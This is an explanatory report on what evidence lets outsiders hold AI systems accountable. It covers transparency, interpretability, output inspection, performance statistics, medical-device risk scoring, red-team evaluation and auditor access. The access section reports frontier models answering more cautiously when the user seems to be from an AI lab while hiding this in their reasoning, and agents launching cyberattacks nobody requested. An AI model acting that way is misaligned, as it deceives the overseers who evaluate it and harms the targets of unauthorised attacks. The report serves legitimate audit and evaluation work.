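# Evidence for holding AI systems accountable: transparency, interpretability, output inspection and performance

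## What accountability requires and the four kinds of evidence

An organisation is accountable for an artificial intelligence (AI) system when someone outside it can demand an explanation of what the organisation did with the system, judge the answer and impose consequences. The outsider may be a regulator, a court or an auditor. These outsiders seldom helped build the system and see little of its daily operation, so they depend on evidence. They may need evidence of how developers made the system, how it arrives at its outputs, what it produced on a given occasion or how often it is right. US bank supervisors had guidance for examining credit-scoring models as early as 1997. Makers of medical software and automated vehicles, employers who screen applicants by machine, and developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time) now face comparable questions.

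### Accountability as a relationship

Several writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted to establish whether European Union institutions had an accountability deficit, but found the word too vague because people used it for openness, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. Bovens narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its actions to the forum. The forum may ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

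Account-giving in this sense usually has three stages. The actor informs the forum about what it did, the forum questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and then the forum judges. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include sanctions, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. Bovens also prefers the milder word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without formal power to punish, and because a body that exposes mismanagement may leave enforcement to a parliament.

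With AI, the actor is usually a company. Often there are two actors, the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The examiner judges the evidence and may be a regulator, an auditor, an accredited certifier or an outside evaluator. Someone in the arrangement must have the power to punish, but it need not be the examiner. Wieringa applied Bovens's scheme to algorithms in a 2020 review and concluded that each phase of a system's life needs its own accountability. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses both ideas and treats the results of staged tests as evidence that a deployer owes to a forum.

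Accountability requires evidence. A court with the power to fine a lender can do little if nobody kept the loan application. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence systems*, add that harm can come from a wrong decision by the system, the way people use it, or both. Without information about the system and its use, an examiner can't tell which caused the harm, and so doesn't know whether to question the provider or the deployer.

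However, evidence is not enough for accountability. A company can publish a long technical report without having to answer to anyone, which is why Bovens counts transparency as a prerequisite for accountability and not as a form of it. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about AI, that transparency and interpretability have little effect unless somebody can hold an organisation to account for failing to provide them.

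In American banking, the amount of evidence a bank produces is separate from the examiner's power to act on it. In April 2026 the federal bank agencies issued new guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions that rest on a model's output. The guidance describes in some detail how a bank should test its models. But it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not draw supervisory criticism for doing so, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* leaves open the possibility of action over violations of law, or over unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Politicians disagree over how much power examiners should have. In October 2026 the senior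 Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Four questions about a system

An examiner works from a claim, which is a testable statement about a system, its use and its limits. A lender might claim that its model refuses no more than 5 percent of applicants who qualify under the lender's policy. Evidence for or against a claim falls into four kinds, depending on which question it answers.

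Transparency is the availability of information about a system's data, design, training, testing and use. The evidence of what was built is mostly in documents, such as descriptions of the training data, records of design choices, test reports and instructions for the deployer.

*How does it work?* Interpretability is the degree to which a knowledgeable person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. A scorecard that adds up ten numbers is interpretable without further explanation. For a large neural network, people often resort to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Such an explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output, but it may not.

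Output inspection examines what a system did in a particular case. It means checking individual outputs or actions, either from records or by running test cases on the system.

Performance evidence consists of measured rates of success, error or harm over a defined set of cases. To measure these rates, the examiner scores each output against a reference standard, the accepted correct answer. Performance before and after deployment needs separate treatment, because testers choose the cases before deployment, while later cases arise in actual use. Performance can differ between the two periods because of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the users or the relation between inputs and outcomes.

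The four kinds of evidence overlap somewhat. A provider's test report is about performance, but it counts as transparency because it is a disclosure. An examiner who reads it learns what the provider reports but has not measured anything. Changing one input and rerunning the system is output inspection, but the result also helps to explain the original decision. In such cases, the conclusion the examiner wants to draw is what matters. The claim that the system refuses an applicant because of her age is an explanation, and it needs more support than the finding that the system's outputs differ between her and an otherwise identical applicant of a different age.

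Other writers in this field use these terms differently. Williams and colleagues surveyed policy documents and found several terms used for the same idea, as well as single terms used for several ideas. A House of Lords committee counted testing a deployed system's performance as a form of transparency. The engineering association IEEE also included under transparency the principle that people should always be able to discover the basis of a particular decision, which others would call interpretability. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for providers of AI hiring systems that must comply with the EU's AI Act, still applies one test to both transparency and interpretability: whether the information provided "to ensure transparency and interpretability" accurately reflects the process that generated the output.

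Williams and colleagues distinguish transparency, the ready availability of relevant information, from interpretability, the ability to understand it, and this report uses the terms in those senses from here on. A developer who publishes every parameter of a network with billions of them is entirely open about the parameters, but the network stays about as hard to understand as before. The opposite occurs when a bank keeps secret a ten-line scorecard that any clerk could follow.

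### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a nurse returns from two years abroad and applies for a $15,000 loan. Her credit file is blank for those two years. A scoring model that the bank bought from a vendor estimates her risk of default at 11 percent, and the bank rejects her because its cutoff is 8 percent. The rejection is a mistake under the bank's written policy, which does not allow gaps in a credit file to count against applicants. The error comes from a data-preparation step that converts every blank month into a missed payment, but nobody at the bank knows this when it rejects her.

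If the examiner begins with transparency, they ask the vendor for its documentation. Good records would include the conversion rule, and perhaps also a note that the training data contained few people with gaps in their files. This would be a valuable lead pointing towards the provider, but it wouldn't establish that the rule decided the nurse's application, which might have failed on income anyway. The source code wouldn't settle the matter either. Hauer and colleagues distinguish the code that trains a model from the code that contains the finished one. They point out that the finished model results from an interaction between training code, settings and data, so neither piece of code is enough by itself to understand the system's behaviour.

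An explanation of the decision gets closer. A post-hoc method ranks the inputs by influence and puts missed payments first, well ahead of income. It also gives the counterfactual that with no missed payments, her estimated risk would have been 6 percent and the bank would have lent. If the explanation is faithful, the examiner knows what caused the refusal. But the explanation also makes the refusal look sensible, because a bank has good reason to turn away someone who missed twenty-four payments. The method takes the inputs as given, so it cannot detect that she missed none. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the related criticism that such methods identify the influential features without establishing whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. Here the standard is the bank's lending policy, which the examiner has to supply.

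Output inspection exposes the false input. The examiner pulls the stored record of the application, sees twenty-four missed payments, and compares it with the nurse's actual credit file, which has none. Resubmitting the application with the months corrected produces an approval. This is probably the most useful evidence for the nurse, since it shows that the refusal was wrong and what the right answer would have been. It doesn't show whether a clerk mistyped one file or a rule has corrupted thousands. This evidence is available only if the bank kept the record. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) observes that AI systems do not store information about their decisions automatically, so designers have to plan for it, whereas a doctor can usually reconstruct a diagnosis when a patient sues.

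To learn how many others the rule has hurt, the examiner needs rates. Before deployment, say, experienced loan officers reviewed the full files of 10,000 past applicants and found all of them eligible under the policy. Their verdict is the reference standard. The model wrongly refuses 3 percent of the 9,800 with unbroken files and 40 percent of the 200 with gaps:

(9,800 × 0.03 + 200 × 0.40) / 10,000 = 374 / 10,000 = 3.74 percent

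The bank's claim of no more than 5 percent holds, but the overall figure does not show that two in five eligible applicants with gaps get the wrong answer. After deployment, the bank starts advertising to people returning from abroad, and the share of eligible applicants with gaps rises from 2 to 15 percent. The model and its error rate within each group have not changed, but the overall rate is now 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 40, or 8.55 percent, so the claim is false.

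Even a perfectly measured rate would not settle the nurse's own complaint, because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, evidence about a system's overall performance cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. They add that some subtle errors and some discrimination appear only in aggregate. In lending, the obvious reference standard is whether borrowers repaid, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. Repayment data can therefore reveal loans the bank should not have made but almost nothing about wrongful refusals, which is why loan officers in the example had to go back through the files.

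### Other ways of dividing the evidence

Doshi-Velez and colleagues divide the tools of accountability into explanation, empirical evidence and theoretical guarantees. They define an explanation as an account that people can understand of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. They recommend explanation for problems that nobody can specify completely in advance, and empirical evidence for problems with well-defined outcomes where society can tolerate waiting for some failures and counting them. They accept that demanding explanations may sometimes reduce accuracy. Specialists still dispute whether good performance can substitute for understanding.

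Theoretical guarantees are proofs, like those that justify trust in encryption, and they have no separate place among the four kinds of evidence. A proof that a credit model never lowers an applicant's score when income rises is very strong evidence about how the model works. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that guarantees need cleanly specified contexts, which real settings often fail to provide. For example, "creditworthy" is hard to define formally. Their scheme has no separate category for documents about how developers built the system, and it classes the experiment of changing an applicant's race and rerunning the decision as explanation, because such an experiment can answer the legal question without exposing trade secrets. Keeping the two separate makes it easier to notice when someone has offered an explanation without running the experiment.

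Hauer and colleagues, who build on Bovens, use two categories. Transparency mechanisms disclose information about a system's development or use, and inspectability mechanisms let a third party explore its behaviour, for example by feeding it artificial cases with known answers. They follow both through eight phases, from setting requirements to evaluating the system in use. Their inspectability category covers both single outputs and error rates, and the nurse's case is a reason to separate those. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead divides accountability into responsibility (who answers to whom), auditability (whether evidence supports the account) and redressability (how the injured party obtains a remedy). All four kinds of evidence fit within auditability, which suggests that much of accountability lies outside evidence.

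Official frameworks tend to be structured around an organisation's work. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published one in 2021 under the headings of governance, data, performance and monitoring. Its performance and monitoring headings correspond roughly to performance before and after deployment, and data falls under transparency. Governance concerns the organisation more than the system.

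Bank supervisors have the longest record here. They issued their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in response to banks' growing reliance on models, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell traces partly to changes in capital rules. It named three core elements of validation, which the consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance described above, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 credit-scoring guidance the same day. The revised guidance keeps the three elements, although Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* finds more emphasis on the quality of a review and less on the reviewers' organisational independence.

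Conceptual soundness covers a model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. Where theory helps little, the new text suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models, so conceptual soundness spans both transparency and interpretability. Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what later happened, and monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Either would give the nurse only limited help. Outcomes analysis may examine outliers, but its purpose is to assess the model, and it could easily miss an isolated wrongful refusal that leaves no later outcome.

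The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The OCC issued a separate framework for these on 4 November 2026, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the US government's new name for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. It has six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance (OCC, 2026). Assurance concerns evidence that a bank's controls continue to work, and draws on testing, documentation, vendor oversight and internal audit. Like the April guidance, the framework contains no enforceable requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner who found the nurse's refusal indefensible would therefore have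 to base any penalty on some other law.

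## Fixing the claim and how much evidence it needs

In the nurse's case, the bank's 5 percent claim became false without anyone lying. The mix of applicants changed, and the claim didn't state which applicants it covered or for how long. An examiner therefore has to settle the exact wording of a claim before looking at any evidence, because that wording determines which evidence counts and how much is enough.

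### From an assurance to a claim

Test results cannot contradict a claim that an AI system is "safe", "accurate" or "fair" until someone attaches a use and a number to it. A testable claim specifies the version of the system, its intended use, the population, the measure of success or error, the threshold and the period.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, has a template for stating a program's intended use and population. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests that a statement of intended use cover the medical purpose, disease, patients, users, setting, any contraindications, and the software's inputs and outputs, including how the outputs fit into clinical work. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical programs as different devices if their intended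 contexts differ.

One of its worked examples is Product X, a fictional program that searches health records for signs of prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes. The sample statement names the patients (adults at risk of diabetes) and the users (medical professionals in general healthcare settings). But it contains no error rate, so a program that rarely worked could still match the description. Suppose a brochure calls Product X "a safe and accurate way to find prediabetes". An examiner could replace this with the following claim, which uses a made-up version number and made-up figures:

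> When medical professionals in general clinics use version 2.1 of Product X from January to December 2027 on adults who are at risk of diabetes but have no diagnosis, the product misses at most 5 percent of patients whose blood test shows prediabetes and wrongly flags at most 20 percent of those whose test does not.

The limit on misses matters because, as IMDRF points out, clinicians are notified only of patients whose estimated likelihood exceeds a cutoff. A clinic is therefore unlikely to discover misses unless someone tests for them. Without the limit on false alarms, a program that flagged everybody would pass.

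A single accuracy figure hides the difference between these errors. Two programs that each make 50 errors in 1,000 patients are both 95 percent accurate, but one might miss 10 sick patients and raise 40 false alarms, while the other misses 40 and raises 10. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does ten, the first program does 140 units of harm and the second does 410. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) found that most recent papers on medical classifiers ignore such differences. In its own analysis, a tenfold change in the relative weight of the two errors raised the overall risk by up to 196 percent.

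A definition of the population should state how common each kind of case is, as well as which cases are included. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94 percent accuracy, and a tester with the opposite mix reports 86 percent. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the accuracy the customer would experience, which is 90.7 percent at the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany. Wiesbrock proposes that the customer describe the operating conditions and the probability of each, and use that description as a requirements document. The paper develops this approach for obstacle detection on automatic trains.

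Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, so that the mix of groups doesn't affect the result. For the bank, "fair" might then mean that eligible applicants with gaps in their files are wrongly refused at a rate at most two percentage points above the rate for other eligible applicants. The bank's model, which wrongly refused 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, would have failed this test before deployment.

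Statistics can't determine whether a 5 percent miss rate is acceptable. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) lists setting such limits and choosing representative test cases among the practical problems of evaluating AI products. An examiner can at least insist that the provider set the limit before testing, because after seeing the results the provider can always choose a limit that the product meets.

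### Risk and the CORE-MD score

Patients may go without a useful tool while it is being examined, so it makes sense to demand more evidence where an error would do more harm. The law might not specify how much more. EU law on medical devices calls for "sufficient" clinical evidence, but *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025) finds it unclear what that means. The common specifications meant to clarify this do not exist. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify devices in the EU, are not allowed to advise a manufacturer in advance which study designs they would accept.

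Fraser and colleagues wrote for CORE-MD (Coordinating Research and Evidence for Medical Devices), an EU-funded project without official status. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device software* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) presents the project's points system for medical software that uses AI. Under this system, software with more points is riskier and so needs more clinical evidence before approval. The score has three domains, one of which, clinical performance, has two parts.

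| Domain | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Strong; easy oversight, full transparency | Moderate; difficult oversight, incomplete transparency | Weak; no oversight or transparency |
| Technical performance | Broad external validation | Narrow external validation | Internal validation only |
| Clinical performance: condition | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
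| Clinical performance: function of the output | Inform | Drive | Diagnose or treat |

Valid clinical association concerns whether the output has a well-founded link to the patient's condition and whether a person can check it. A black-box program can still get 1 point if, for example, it outlines an organ on a scan, because the clinician can see the outline over the image and judge it. Technical performance depends on how far the test data differed from the training data. Internal validation uses test data from the same institution, equipment and group of patients as the training data, whereas broad external validation uses other centres, equipment, observers and patients. The levels of clinical performance resemble those in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), where information that only informs care triggers no immediate or near-term action, and information that drives care guides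 the next test or treatment.

The total ranges from 4 to 12, but a low total could include a very high score on one part. Rademakers and colleagues therefore advise extended evaluation before approval if the clinical performance score is at least 5, or if the clinical and technical performance scores add up to at least 6. An earlier draft by Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2023), *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI*, also assigns any total of 8 or more to extended evaluation.

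IMDRF's 2014 document includes the example of a program that analyses heart rate data to help a clinician diagnose arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. IMDRF classes this as driving care in a serious condition, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 points for clinical performance. Suppose the maker tested the program at several hospitals that had supplied no training data and had different monitors and patients. Technical performance then scores 1 point. Suppose also that clinicians can check the program's suggestions against the heart recording, but only with difficulty, which adds 2 points. The total is 7, the combined clinical and technical score is 5, and the program qualifies for the less extensive route. If the test hospitals had shared equipment with the training hospitals, technical performance would score 2, the combined score would be 6, and the program would need extended evaluation.

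The less extensive route postpones some of the evidence. The 2023 draft requires clean data, validation and a pilot study of usefulness and safety before any product is released. Only makers of products in the extended band must also show before release how well users cope with the product, how effective it is in a comparative study and whether it remains safe at scale. Makers of lower-risk products can supply this evidence after release, when all products need monitoring for performance, safety and drift. For instance, a maker might release a tool after a study large enough for the general population but too small for some minorities, as long as it warns users about the gap. This arrangement depends on good follow-up, and Rademakers and colleagues want regulators to withdraw a product if later evidence shows that its risks outweigh its benefits.

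Support for the approach comes from a Delphi process, in which experts vote independently over several rounds and the organisers revise statements that fall short. Thirty-three clinical experts took part in the first round and 26 in the second, and a statement needed 70 percent to pass. Ninety percent backed an approach based on risk and benefit, 80 percent backed the idea of a scoring system, and 88 percent agreed that low-risk devices with a clear benefit could reach the market with graded evidence and formal follow-up. The votes are stronger support for having a score than for its particular points and cutoffs, and Rademakers and colleagues call for a scientific evaluation of the scoring system.

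IMDRF's 2014 framework uses only the two factors that make up clinical performance. Software that diagnoses or treats in a critical situation falls into category IV, the highest, and software that informs care for a non-serious condition falls into category I. The arrhythmia program is in category II however well its maker has tested it, because the category doesn't depend on transparency or the strength of the evidence. IMDRF grades the danger of the use, while CORE-MD combines that danger with how much anyone already knows about the product, which suits an examiner deciding what further evidence to request. However, a total of 8 can describe either a well-tested product with a dangerous use or a poorly tested one with a milder use, so the examiner also needs to look at the scores that make up the total.

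In its 2025 document, IMDRF lists fifteen features that affect risk, including the user's training, the time available to review an output, the software's autonomy and how it changes after release, but does not assign them points. It also notes that experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail, and suggests assuming that it does fail and working out the resulting harm.

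### Objections to scoring

Critics can fairly call the weights arbitrary. Each step adds one point, so going from a serious to a critical condition counts the same as going from broad to narrow validation. Rademakers and colleagues offer no measurements showing that the two add equal risk. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* scores AI systems on a different set of factors, namely autonomy, departure from standard care, contact with patients and clinical risk. A panel of four experts first rated these factors. IMDRF doubts that rigid categories are always possible, because the features interact and carry unequal weight.

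Rademakers and colleagues accept that their score could seem oversimplified, but reply that it helps people decide where to focus effort and that notified bodies must still appraise the overall balance of benefit and risk. This is a good defence of using the score to sort products, but it wouldn't justify approving or refusing one on points alone. An examiner can check how much the result depends on the weights by raising each doubtful item by one step. If the product changes band, as the arrhythmia program does, the decision needs reasons beyond the total score.

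Gaming is probably the more serious problem, because the provider writes the statement of intended use. A program that diagnoses acute stroke from brain images scores the full 6 for clinical performance. If the provider describes it as merely informing the doctor, it scores 4 and falls below the cutoff, even though the software is the same. IMDRF assigns a product with several uses to the highest category among them, but counts only the uses in the provider's statement. Rademakers and colleagues would score the most critical use possible, since doctors may use a tool outside its original purpose. They also give no credit for a provider's plan to have a human verify the output, because the result would depend on the skill of unknown users.

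Scoring the most critical use could leave few diagnostic tools in the band meant to spare them extended evaluation, because examiners could imagine a critical use for most of them. For example, an emergency department could use the arrhythmia program on patients in immediate danger, which would raise its clinical performance score to 5 and require extended evaluation regardless of testing. A reasonable compromise might be to count any use that the instructions, marketing or records of actual use make likely, even if the official statement omits it.

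### How many cases without a failure

The number of test cases needed depends on the threshold in the claim and can't be derived from the CORE-MD score or an IMDRF category. The calculation is short for a test in which the system makes no errors.

Let p be the system's true error rate. The system gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and gets n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The examiner wants a system with an error rate as high as p to have at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean result:

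(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

This is 59 cases for an error rate of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent, and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. When the error rate p is small, the number of cases is close to 3/p, so a threshold ten times stricter requires about ten times as many.

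The examiner can then state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below p, meaning that a system at or above p would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular system is below p may differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on what the examiner knew beforehand. Good systems can also fail the test. If the threshold is 1 percent, a system with a true error rate of 0.1 percent is ten times better than required, but it will still make at least one error in 299 cases about a quarter of the time.

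The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Testing a system on 300 scans from 30 patients provides less information than testing it on one scan each from 300 patients, because whatever causes an error on one scan of a patient may cause an error on the next. Testing a chatbot on rewordings of the same few questions has the same problem.

The cases must also represent the population in the claim, so examiners may want to sample from real records. Even then, the bound applies only to the population as a whole. In the bank's original population, a random sample of 299 eligible applicants would include about six with gaps in their files. Six correct decisions rule out only error rates above 39 percent. To bring the bound for that group down to 5 percent, the examiner would need to test 59 applicants from it and find no errors.

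The system must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. If the provider retrains the model, the results from the 299 cases apply to a version that is no longer in use. The formula assumes that the reference standard is correct, so an error the standard misses would count as a success.

One error in 299 cases raises the 95 percent bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. The examiner can still support a 1 percent threshold with one error in 473 cases, but has to plan for 473 from the start. If the examiner runs 299 cases and adds 174 only after seeing one error, a system with a true error rate of 1 percent gets two chances to pass and does so about 7.6 percent of the time. The provider also can't repair the fault and continue the count, because any repair produces a new version that needs a new test. Wiesbrock points out that developers can't find and correct a faulty line in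 a neural network as they would in ordinary software.

### Models with no single use

General-purpose models are the hardest to score and the hardest to fix a claim for. Rademakers and colleagues exclude large language models from their system. The same model may summarise a letter and suggest a drug dose, so scoring it by its most critical use would put it at the top of the scale for every task.

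Tying the claim to a specific use partly solves this problem. IMDRF advises assessing each function of a multi-purpose product separately, and a hospital that builds a triage tool on a general model can state the patients, users and error rates for that tool. But the hospital is the deployer, so its claim doesn't settle what the model's provider should have to show.

The provider can make claims about types of harm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) studies tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the model, the method of provoking harm, the rule for scoring an output as harmful, the assumed attacker and how evaluators sample their attempts. A claim about a general-purpose model therefore has to specify these, much as a claim about a medical device specifies the patients and clinics it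 covers.

Kaur also arrives at 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1 percent. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, exceeds that number but is far too small for rarer harms. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77 percent as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent as from a model with half that rate, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Even 100,000 independent prompts can't usefully distinguish a harm rate from half that rate for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

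How much a single failure matters depends on the claim. A model with a 1 percent harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 attempts, so seeing only one is evidence that the true rate is lower. But if the provider claims that the model cannot produce a certain output at all, one reproduced failure is nearly decisive evidence against that claim, and no number of clean results could have established it.

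For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends better attacks over longer lists of prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt then provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful output would for a harm rate of 0.1 percent. These success rates are illustrative, and an examiner would need to know the real ones. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence either way.

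## Who examines, with what access and independence

Anyone with an account can put hundreds of prompts to a public chatbot. But an examiner needs the developer's permission or a legal right of access to find out what data the chatbot was trained on, or how the developer responded to a failed internal test. An examiner's access determines which claims they can test. Readers of the examiner's report also have to consider who chose the examiner, who paid, and who could delete parts of the report before publication.

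### Levels of access

With black-box access, an examiner can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access extends to the model's parameters and internal computations. Many arrangements fall between the two, such as when a provider reveals the probability the model assigns to each answer or lets the examiner further train a copy of the model. Access to documents and staff is separate, because it concerns the organisation as well as the model.

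| Access | What the examiner gets | Claims it can test | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Error rates; whether changing one input changes the output | Why the output changed; how developers trained the system; that a harmful output is impossible |
| Partial | Also scores, probabilities, reasoning traces or further training | How close a case came to the cutoff; whether further training brings out a hidden ability | Which internal computations produced the output |
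| White-box | Parameters and internal computations | Which internal features influence an output; whether attacks designed from the parameters succeed | Where the training data came from; how staff monitor the system |
| Documents and staff | Records, code, data, logs and interviews | Whether the company followed its own procedures | How well the system performs, unless the examiner also tests it |

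Deeper access to the model doesn't always help an examiner find the fault. In the nurse's case, an examiner with black-box access can resubmit her corrected application, and one with partial access can also see her risk score. White-box access to the scoring model adds very little, because the faulty rule changes the data before it reaches the model. An examiner would find the rule in the vendor's data-preparation code, and might also learn of it from a short conversation with the engineer who wrote it.

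Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access. To decide how much more access auditors need, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that rejects an assumption if the evidence would be too unlikely were it true.

The choice of starting assumption matters most when access is scarce. Suppose the bank allows only 20 test applications from eligible people, and the model approves all 20. A model that wrongly refuses 5 percent of such applicants would still approve all 20 about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). If the examiner starts by assuming that the model breaks the 5 percent limit, 20 approvals are too few to reject that assumption, and the bank has failed to support its claim. But the same result gives no reason to doubt the model if the examiner starts by assuming that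 it complies. A provider can benefit from restricting access when the examiner assumes compliance, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the provider.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to provoke a failure, train the model further to look for abilities it doesn't normally display, and study its internal workings. The difference is largest for rare faults. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, an auditor who samples inputs at random needs about three million queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Knowing the parameters can shorten the search but doesn't guarantee success.

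Queries may also mislead examiners if a model's answers depend on who is asking. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, as Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, though the effects were small on average. The behaviour has become harder to spot because newer models no longer mention in their reasoning traces that they recognise the user, as older ones sometimes did.

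The timing of access matters too. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that its developer is about to release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use. Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which a group of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The behaviour arose too early in development for tests of the final checkpoint to catch it.

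The access an examiner needs depends on the claim being tested, as Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI illustrates. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo is to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. To test the claim that strong evaluations don't elicit subversion, Apollo could mainly query the models. To test the claim that training did not encourage it, Apollo needs training data and earlier checkpoints. The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use requires OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI also claims that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which Apollo can hardly check without seeing both the reasoning and the monitors meant to catch it.

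### Why providers limit access

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives this kind of misuse as one reason for withholding information, since some of what it knows could help malicious actors. Its other reason is commercial sensitivity, particularly about computing resources and training. Privacy is also an obstacle to examining records of actual use, which may contain medical questions or loan applications from people who never agreed to show them to an auditor.

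Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce these risks. A provider can build an interface through which auditors run white-box tests without being able to copy the parameters. It can also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises and sign confidentiality agreements. For private records, the provider could run the examiner's search on its own computers and return only counts, or a sample without names. But with all these methods, the examiner relies on the provider's tools. An examiner who suspects that a search has left out records needs a way to check, such as planting a few known records and seeing whether the search finds them.

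Competing AI companies have already given an outside evaluator fairly deep access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Concerns about secrecy evidently don't rule out useful access, although companies may be less willing to give it on other subjects.

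Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. He wants auditors to have access primarily to company staff, who can explain which documents matter.

### Who can demand evidence

In December 2026, some arrangements for examining AI are laws and others are promises.

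| Arrangement | Binding on companies? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Duties apply since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not yet | Postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
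| New York and Illinois laws similar to SB 53 | Yes, once in force | New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 |
| US government testing agreements | No | Companies take part voluntarily |
| White House accord | No | Published on 29 September 2026 |
| Federal bills | No | Congress has passed none of the main proposals |

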